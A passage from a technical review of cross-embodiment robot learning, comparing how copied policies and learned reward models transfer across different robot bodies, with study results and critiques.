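The main algorithm in the study, implicit Q-learning, is closer to copying than this may sound. It trains the policy to minimize

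$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big]$$

Here $V(s)$ estimates the total future reward from state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ estimates it for taking action $a$ there, and $\beta$ controls how much the difference between them matters. The policy copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that look better than usual. If all the weights were equal, this would be ordinary behavioural cloning.

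The researchers used 16 simulated robots: nine quadrupeds, six bipeds and a hexapod. Each robot contributed a million steps. With recordings from expert policies, pooling made no difference, and the average score was about 63 either way. The researchers then used recordings in which 70% of the steps came from the early, clumsy part of training:

| Robot | Trained on its own data | Trained on all 16 robots' data |
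|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, a quadruped | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger, a quadruped | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| Unitree H1, a humanoid | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| NAO, a small humanoid | 91.6 | 86.4 |
| Cassie, a biped | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Average of all 16 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

The H1 and G1 did well when trained alone on the same mixture of good and bad steps, so poor data can't be the only cause. The lack of similar robots in the pool may have contributed, but NAO and another small humanoid lost only about 5 points each.

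They trace the harm to conflicting gradients. A gradient is the change to the network's weights that would most improve performance on a given set of examples. If the gradient from the H1's examples raises a weight and the gradient from a quadruped's lowers it, the changes partly cancel. Such conflicts were more common when the researchers added more poor data or more varied robots. Robots with similar bodies tended to have more compatible gradients, with a correlation of 0.63 across all pairs.

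They have weaker evidence that gradient conflict determines which robots gain and which lose. They report a correlation of 0.815 between the compatibility of a robot's gradients and its change in score, but they counted only the six of 16 robots whose scores changed by more than 10 points.

To address this, the researchers grouped robots with similar structures and updated the policy for one group at a time, which raised the average score from 37.6 to 52.0. Random groups scored 38.7, and groups based on the type and number of legs scored 34.5, lower than the ungrouped policy. But grouping also increases the number of updates. An ungrouped policy with the same number of updates scored 44.2, so nearly half the improvement may have come from the extra updates.

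Grouping also raised the score of a policy trained only by copying, from 30.5 to 43.0. Extra updates may again explain some of the gain, but it suggests that training data from different robots can interfere during copying too.

Data from other robots can still help a robot that does worse when all the robots train together. When the researchers trained the network on the other robots first and then on the G1 alone, the G1 learned faster than it did from scratch. This resembles Lin and colleagues' finding that other robots' data is most useful in an earlier phase.

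A policy can also learn to rely on the wrong feature of pooled data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes this to the makeup of the large datasets used to train robot policies, in which each contributing dataset has little variety and the datasets differ greatly from one another.

If one laboratory records only drawer-opening on a red table and another records only apple-picking on a white one, the table's colour perfectly predicts the right task in the pooled data, so the network can learn to ignore the instruction. A robot asked to pick up an apple from the red table may then reach for the drawer. The robot's own appearance could become a similar shortcut if each kind of robot performs different tasks. Recordings of two robots doing the same task would remove that shortcut, which may be another reason why pairing helped.

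### Similar robots, or more of them?

*Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that there is no support for choosing robots that resemble the target to avoid interference in pooled data. The study tested all 812 ordered pairs of 29 simulated robots. For each pair, it froze the middle layers of a policy cloned on one robot and trained new input and output layers on 30 demonstrations from the other.

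On average, policies that also used data from a source robot succeeded 35.4% of the time, compared with 34.6% for policies trained from scratch on the same 30 demonstrations. The similarity of the two robots' bodies, measured from features such as mass, number of joints and reach, didn't predict which pairs gained more. The choice of source robot made no more difference than random variation between trials would.

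This result is weaker than the title suggests. With an average gain of less than one percentage point, there was almost no transfer for similarity, or anything else, to predict. The experiment mainly shows that a frozen network trained on one robot helps another robot very little. Most large policies instead learn from many robots at once, and developers usually keep adjusting more of the network afterwards.

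A control experiment shows that the method can detect some transfer. With only five demonstrations on three arms, a frozen network from the same kind of arm raised success by 12.1 points, compared with 5.4 for one from a different arm. However, the first network had also trained on the same task with that arm.

In the preprint, one model used 13 features of a robot to predict how much that robot would gain from pre-training on the other 28. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.762 with the actual gains, while noting only whether the robot was an arm gave 0.834. Arms started from a lower success rate and had more room to improve, so the model may have learned little about the robots' bodies beyond whether they were arms.

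The same study tested whether more kinds of robot help when the total amount of data stays fixed. Using 120 recorded episodes from one source robot gave an average success rate of 52.1%, while dividing the 120 among six robots gave 45.9%. The difference could be chance, but using more kinds of robot did not give better results at any of the three dataset sizes tested. The preprint cites *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) as consistent with this result for manipulation.

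The preprint's result and that of the study of a thousand walking robots seem to conflict, but they are compatible if a policy first needs enough data from each robot. Dividing the preprint's 120 episodes among six robots leaves only 20 for each. In the walking study, the variety of bodies became the limit only after extra recordings of the same robots had almost stopped helping. The preprint also says that more bodies might help when there is much more data.

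### Does the gripper's path carry over?

A policy might learn from another robot's data what objects look like and what instructions mean. It might also learn what path the gripper should take, or how to manage contact, including when to close the gripper, how hard to press and how to recover from a slip. Better perception and language understanding can explain the results of the navigation study and much of the work by Lin and colleagues. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether a policy learns the path from other robots.

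One study trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to predict extra information about each recording along with the robot's actions. Depending on the version, this information was a box around the relevant objects, a phrase such as "move left and down", or a trace of where the gripper would travel in the camera image. Each of these should be similar whichever robot does the task.

The source data came from three simulated arms, the IIWA, Kinova3 and UR5e. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on this data plus 50 demonstrations per task from a new arm. The new demonstrations covered little of the variation in kitchens and objects, so success depended heavily on what the policy had learned from the other arms.

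All three kinds of information helped, gripper traces generally the most, followed by the motion phrases and then the boxes. This ranking suggests that a policy can also learn the gripper's route from another robot, since the boxes would probably have done better if the main obstacle had been recognizing objects. However, a trace depends on perception too, because it starts from what the camera sees.

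On every task except turning on a tap, the benefit also grew with the amount of data from other arms. Averaged over tasks, predicting the extra information raised success by 5% when the policy had only the target robot's demonstrations, by 15% with 900 source demonstrations per task, and by 19% with 3,000. The tap task varied less between kitchens and needed less outside data.

Sridhar and colleagues then removed the source arms' actions from the first phase of training, leaving only images, object boxes and gripper traces. On two pick-and-place tasks, this still improved success by 14% over training on the target robot alone, and by 11% over using the source recordings with actions but without boxes and traces. Most of what carried over evidently didn't depend on the source robots' motor commands.

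The target robots included two versions of the Panda arm, one with a Robotiq gripper of a type used in the source data and one with the Panda's original gripper, which was not in the source data. With the familiar gripper, 3,000 demonstrations per task from other arms often did as well as 900 from the Panda itself. With the unfamiliar gripper, they did significantly worse, and pre-training without actions did not help. Both versions used the same arm, so the gripper was probably what limited transfer. This is also a reason not to dismiss body similarity altogether, as the unreviewed preprint does, because a single similarity score for two whole robots could hide the importance of the gripper.

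These simulated arms shared a controller and had the same distribution of tasks, scenes and camera positions. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that this made the paths easier to match. They also used the simulated recordings to help train two real arms with different control systems. Adding only the simulated data improved task progress by just 7% over training on real demonstrations alone. Also training the policy to predict boxes, phrases and traces added a further 28%.

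The main findings so far differ in what they show a policy can take from another body:

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Navigation data helped an arm reach the object in a picture | Perception, mainly of position and distance |
| Other robots' data helped Lin and colleagues with changed scenes and new instructions, but not with familiar tasks | Perception and language |
| RT-2-X used spatial words from WidowX recordings, and a robot learned to sort eggs by colour from people | Perception and language, or a rule about where things go |
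| Human recordings improved predictions of wrist position, but not consistently of fingertips | The path of the hand, but not finger control |
| Gripper traces helped Sridhar and colleagues more than object boxes | The path of the gripper, in scenes the target robot's data lacked |
| Trajectory-paired recordings raised success across different morphologies from 28% to 64% | The path of the gripper, when it suits both bodies |
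| ALOHA hung up tape, and two UR5e arms folded a t-shirt | A sequence of movements missing from the robot's own data for that task |

Only the last four rows support the claim that behaviour transfers, and in most of those "behaviour" means where the hand goes. The results in the first three rows would be much the same if a policy had only learned to see and understand better.

### Contact and the work left on each new robot

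Contact is the hardest of these to study, and none of the data comparisons isolates it. In simulation, the paired recordings helped most with turning a mug upright, which takes a secure grasp and a turn of the wrist. But on real robots, they helped less with stacking blocks than with putting a strawberry in a pot, a difference the researchers attribute to the precision that stacking requires.

Lin and colleagues tested three long tasks that included capping a bottle and placing a wine glass in a rack. A policy pre-trained on all the useful kinds of extra data, then fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations of each task, completed 90.2% of the steps on average. A policy pre-trained only on the team's own robot data did worse, often because it couldn't line up the cap or grasp a transparent cup. Extra data therefore seems to help with fine manipulation, at least once the robot has its own demonstrations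 to learn from. But the extra data included captions and general images as well as data from other robots, so the policy may have become more precise because it could locate the cup better.

Domae and colleagues surveyed what engineers still have to do before a shared model can run on a particular robot. Three researchers classified 21 systems or groups of methods by what each shares between robots, from general knowledge of tasks, through perception and object motion, to actions and details of the body. They also classified each by where most of the remaining work lies, from linking plans with the robot's existing skills to safe stopping and recovery.

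When methods shared something closer to physical movement, the work left in adapting to a new robot tended to be more physical too. OpenVLA shares actions, but an engineer still has to match its outputs to the new robot's controller. Systems that record people's movements with handheld grippers can complete that step but still have trouble turning the recorded motion into stable contact.

The classification is based on judgement rather than measurement. All three researchers agreed on what was shared for 16 of the 21 groups, but they agreed on where work remained for only 10. Most disagreements were about whether the main difficulty was the controller or the contact that came after it.

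Domae and colleagues placed none of the 21 groups in the category for safety and recovery. They take this to mean that researchers have yet to make safety and recovery a central aim of work on these models, not that they have solved the problem. A policy may carry over a good path to a cup, but the new robot's engineers may still have to decide what the robot does if the cup slips.

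## Do learned rewards cross bodies any better?

Copied policies transfer better than the old argument suggests, but they need varied data, compatible formats and a lot of engineering. A learned reward might need less, if it is right for the new body and the robot can find behaviour that earns it.

### When does an inferred reward survive new dynamics?

A demonstration usually fits many rewards, as the two-joint arm showed, and those rewards can favour different behaviour once the body changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived conditions under which a learned reward still transfers well. They define a reward as transferring to within $\varepsilon$ if a policy optimized for it under the new dynamics scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on the true reward.

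They assume that the expert also earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. An expert with nothing else to gain would then act at random, so a reward of zero no longer fits purposeful behaviour. The reward is still ambiguous because of shaping, which adds bonuses for moving between states that cancel over a long run. Which bonuses cancel depends on the dynamics, because the same command leads to different states on different bodies. A false bonus that can't be detected from one expert's behaviour may therefore be detectable from the behaviour of an expert with another body.

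Earlier theorists had shown that two experts with the same reward and different dynamics can be enough to identify that reward, apart from a constant added everywhere. But their proofs assumed that the learner knew both experts' policies perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example of what can go wrong when the learner has only demonstrations.

The example has a good state, a bad state and two actions. On one body, the expert ends up in the bad state 75% of the time whatever it does. On a second body, it ends up there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state makes staying there very slightly more likely. The choice of action hardly matters on either body, so both experts act almost at random. A learner could infer the opposite of the true reward, favouring the bad state, and both experts would still look nearly optimal. On a third body, where one action leaves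 the good state and the other stays in it, a policy trained on that reward would tend to leave the good state.

Demonstrations reveal what an expert wants only where its actions make a difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two bodies differ in what their demonstrations can reveal. For each body, the changes to the reward that its demonstrations can't detect form a flat subspace, comparable to a plane through the origin. The measure is an angle $\theta$ between the two subspaces (the second principal angle, since the smallest is always zero). If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, that reward transfers to any dynamics to within

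$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. Shrinking the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes the guarantee about 66 times weaker. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only dynamics close to the expert's own. Another option is to restrict the kind of reward, for example to functions of the state alone, as Fu and colleagues did with the ant.

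These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward may well transfer without meeting them. The guarantee is very loose. With one common choice of variety bonus, a discount factor of 0.9, and a maximum reward equal to the weight on the bonus, the bound contains a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. The theory also assumes that the bodies share one finite set of states and actions, but a six-joint arm and a seven-joint arm have different states and actions.

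The researchers tested the idea in a simulated grid, where wind pushed one expert north and the other east. When stronger wind made the two experts' dynamics differ more, the inferred reward worked better under a south wind. It also worked better in a windless grid where every command moved the agent in a different direction from before, which is the closest the experiment comes to a new body.

So a reward inferred from one demonstrator isn't generally guaranteed to work on another body. Collecting demonstrations from bodies that differ enough remedies this. Varied bodies also helped the copied policies for walking robots.

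### Rewards and copies on the same unseen dynamics

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which dynamics an expert should demonstrate under when demonstrations are expensive. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations under each of the available dynamics in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates which dynamics would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, requests a demonstration under them, and repeats.

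The error across the available dynamics provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For other dynamics, some error can remain however many demonstrations the expert gives, because none of the available dynamics reveals the relevant part of the reward.

In a test with 100 simulated mazes, a version of the method that skipped the initial cycle did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes that couldn't be solved. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, an expert's random wandering shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

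The study also contains a direct comparison with copying. The researchers generated small problems with 20 states and five actions, and gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten dynamics. They then tested the results on 1,000 unseen dynamics. In one kind of training set, all ten dynamics differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the other some were much more alike than others. These are the worst-case losses of true reward, multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

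| What the learner inferred or copied | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative dynamics chosen | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, dynamics taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one training dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned policy, one training dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitation policy trained for varied dynamics (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

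When the demonstrations covered only one dynamics, the cloned policy did somewhat better than the inferred reward. This fits the theory, since a single expert leaves much of the reward undetermined. The inferred reward did better when the demonstrations covered several dynamics, though the cloned policy also did far better in the evenly varied set than the one cloned under a single dynamics.

The comparison gives the reward an important advantage. For each test, software computed a new policy that was optimal for the inferred reward under those exact dynamics, while the imitation methods had to use one policy everywhere, without any description of the dynamics. It would have been fairer to include a policy that takes the body as an input, like the one that controlled the generated walking robots, but Villin and colleagues didn't. They also tested only problems small enough to solve exactly,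 and left larger ones to future work. Their results therefore support the old argument for cases where the new body is fully known and practice in simulation takes very little computation.

### A visual measure of progress

A robot rarely has direct access to the state of its environment, so a practical reward often has to come from camera images. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) learned such a reward in *XIRL* from videos of several bodies doing the same task. The videos contained no motor commands, so there were no actions for a policy to copy.

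Their method trains a network $\phi$ that turns each video frame into 32 numbers. Training takes a frame from one body's video, finds the closest match in another body's video, and then looks for the closest match to that back in the original. The network learns to make this round trip end where it began. To achieve this, it has to give similar numbers to frames at the same stage of the task, even when one body works faster than the other. The reward for a state $s$ is then

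$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the average of the numbers for the final frames of all the videos, and $\kappa$ sets the scale. The reward rises as the scene comes to look like a finished task.

The main test was a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent had to sweep three pieces of debris into a zone. The four agents were three sticks of different lengths and a round gripper with two moving arms. The long stick could push all the debris at once, while the gripper often had to move one piece at a time and took more than twice as long on average. The researchers held out each agent in turn, learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations by each of the other three, and used that reward to train the held-out agent by reinforcement learning.

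Zakka and colleagues report learning curves averaged over five training runs. All four held-out agents learned better with XIRL's reward than with the other learned rewards. In some cases, they learned faster than with the true reward, which was based on how much debris had reached the zone by the end of the episode. A reward that rises gradually gives the learner more information than a score given only at the end.

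This is what the old argument would lead us to expect, since a new body learned to do the task in its own way from a reward learned on other bodies. The gripper was probably the hardest test, because the medium stick falls between two of the bodies used to learn its reward. But all the agents were simulated, and the policies received exact positions, so only the reward had to generalize to the new agent's appearance.

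In another test, Zakka and colleagues trained a simulated Sawyer arm with a reward learned from real videos of people pushing an object. The arm learned faster than it did with the simulator's success signal, or with an earlier method that needed people to match human and robot frames by hand. They did not train a policy on a real robot.

XIRL also assumes that every video ends in success, since it uses the final frames to define the goal. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies the case where some demonstrations from different bodies fail.

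### General-purpose reward models

XIRL needs a new reward for every task. More recent projects train one vision-language model to judge many tasks on many robots from a video and an instruction. They use much of the same data as cross-embodiment policies, but demonstrations almost always succeed, which is a problem because a model that has seen only successes has little basis for recognizing a failure.

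*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) solves this by changing the instruction instead of the video. If a robot put a pepper in a pot, the software might pair the recording with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and give it a low score. The software also cuts successful recordings short to show unfinished tasks. The resulting model scores each attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete).

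On 2,831 test episodes from 14 kinds of robot, the larger model had an average error of 0.665 points, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best general model tested. The test excluded tasks that were in the training data but not robots that were, so it doesn't measure transfer to unseen bodies. Even so, accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. On recordings of a pair of xArms, the larger model's average error was 1.394 points, more than twice its overall average.

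*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) did include unseen robots. The team trained a reward model on over a million recordings, including failures, from 21 embodiments. The model predicts progress at every frame and learns to judge which of two attempts went better. Learning from comparisons lets it use failed attempts that nobody has scored.

For testing, the team recorded 976 new attempts at three institutions, covering six embodiments, including human hands. Three of the six were absent from the training data. In successful videos, Robometer's progress scores had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time, compared with 0.92 in new recordings from the datasets it had trained on. Robometer therefore showed no obvious loss on the team's recordings, but this is a weak measure because a score that simply rose with time would get a perfect correlation. A version trained only to predict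 progress reached 0.93 but was poor at telling good attempts from bad ones.

Ranking attempts is the more demanding test. Robometer's rank agreement with people's judgements of failed, partly successful and successful attempts was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If there were no ties, that would mean putting about 82% of pairs in the right order. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. But these scores combine familiar and unfamiliar embodiments, so they don't show how accurate the models are on the unfamiliar ones alone.

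A more direct test used the SO-101, a robot absent from Robometer's training data. Robometer scored a mixture of good and poor demonstrations from that robot on two tasks, and a policy then learned from the scored recordings by implicit Q-learning, without further practice. Its success rate averaged 2.4 times that of policies trained on the best alternative reward, so the reward apparently carried over well enough to be useful on an unseen robot. However, only the reward model was zero-shot. The policy still needed demonstrations from the SO-101, whereas LAP-3B needed none from the YAM.

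Rewards can be computed without camera images if a simulator supplies the positions of objects and joints. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), a system learned to construct rewards by training on 20 tasks with a simulated ShadowHand, a hand with many joints. Its developers then applied it to single-arm robots in a different simulator, without collecting new data or adapting it. Success rates were 64% for picking up a cube, 89% for opening a cabinet door and 80% for turning a tap. The developers chose tasks whose rewards depended on quantities the system already represented, so the experiment tests transfer to a new body more than transfer to a new task.

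### What a new robot still has to pay

A reward model outputs a single number however many joints the robot has, so it is easier to share across robots than a policy. Researchers don't have to choose a padded vector, align coordinate axes or find normalization limits for the reward. The new robot still has to learn how to control its own body.

On a Franka set-up of the DROID type, Liang and colleagues used Robometer's rewards to improve a π0 policy. Success on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice. The model decided when each attempt was over, and a person only had to reset the scene. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a WidowX, with 6,000 steps of practice per task and 20 test trials:

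| Source of the reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gains with RoboReward are too large to be explained by chance, but the gap between it and the human judge could be due to chance. Neither experiment used an unfamiliar kind of robot, and both began with a copied policy that already sometimes succeeded.

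*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a set of long tasks on which the initial model succeeded in only 0.4% of episodes. The model's developers argue that reinforcement learning could hardly have worked from that starting point, because a model that almost never succeeds receives almost no reward. The same problem would arise on a new body where a copied policy always fails, as UMI did on the OpenYAM, even though that is where a better policy is most needed.

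Rewarding partial progress helps policies learn with less practice. In simulation, policies trained from scratch with rewards from a version of Robometer learned two unseen tasks with between a quarter and half of the practice they needed when rewarded only for success. Practising in a simulator saves wear on the real robot, but it requires a good model of the robot's body and, as with the thousand walking robots, a lot of computing.

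A reward computed from camera images has to work with unfamiliar grippers and viewpoints, just as a policy does. An error in the reward can do more harm than an error in the policy, because the robot may learn to repeat the mistake rather than just fail one attempt. In the Franka experiment, the RoboReward model often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object. The attempt then ended early and training reinforced the mistake.

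When the demonstrated path already suits the new robot, a copied policy is therefore likely to need less practice, since LAP-3B could try its tasks without any. Practice is easier to justify when the robot has to move in a way that nobody has demonstrated, as the ant with two disabled legs did.

The robot experiments don't measure this trade-off directly. XIRL's videos contained no actions for a policy to copy, while the RoboReward and Robometer experiments mainly compare one reward with another. The closest comparison, by Villin and colleagues, used learners that weren't robots. A direct test would train a policy and a reward on the same recordings from several robots, then try both on the same unseen robot and measure how much practice and how many new demonstrations each one used.

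### Copying first, then improving with a reward

Physical Intelligence combined the two methods in π*0.6 (2025), whose recordings later became part of the training data for π0.7. The training method for π*0.6, RECAP, starts with demonstrations of many tasks. One network learns to estimate how well a task is going, and the policy learns to copy the demonstrated actions.

The estimate then serves to sort actions into better and worse ones. Suppose it puts the remaining time for folding a shirt at 30 seconds. If a one-second movement leaves 24 seconds to go, it has saved five seconds more than expected. If the cloth slips and 40 seconds remain, the movement has made things worse. In the notation used earlier for implicit Q-learning, each action receives the label

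$$I_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q(o_t, A_t) - V(o_t) > \epsilon_\ell \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon_\ell$ is a threshold for the task. The policy receives this label as an extra input while it learns from the recordings, and at run time the operator asks for actions with the good label. Implicit Q-learning gives better actions more weight, whereas RECAP tells the network which ones they are. Physical Intelligence could also have strengthened the label's influence at run time, but found that this can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

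In the full method, the robot then practises the tasks, people correct some of its mistakes, and the new recordings are added to the training data. Copying gives the robot a policy good enough to practise with, so it avoids the problem of never earning a reward. Training on the reward then lets the policy become better than the average demonstration.

None of this requires the reward to cross bodies, and π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e arms by copying alone. RECAP's training method can also move to another robot without Physical Intelligence's trained estimate of progress. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that RECAP's official code and trained models weren't available when the RePO-VLA team submitted their paper, so they later adapted an open-source reproduction to a Dobot robot.

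A policy trained with rewards on one body can also carry over to another without further training, though this transfers the policy rather than the reward. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, developers trained a model by reinforcement learning on a simulated single-arm Franka, then tested it on a two-armed ARX robot in a different simulator. It succeeded in 39.9% of episodes of a general picking-up task, compared with 10.7% before the reinforcement learning. On aligning blocks, the gain was much smaller, from 13.0% to 17.0%.
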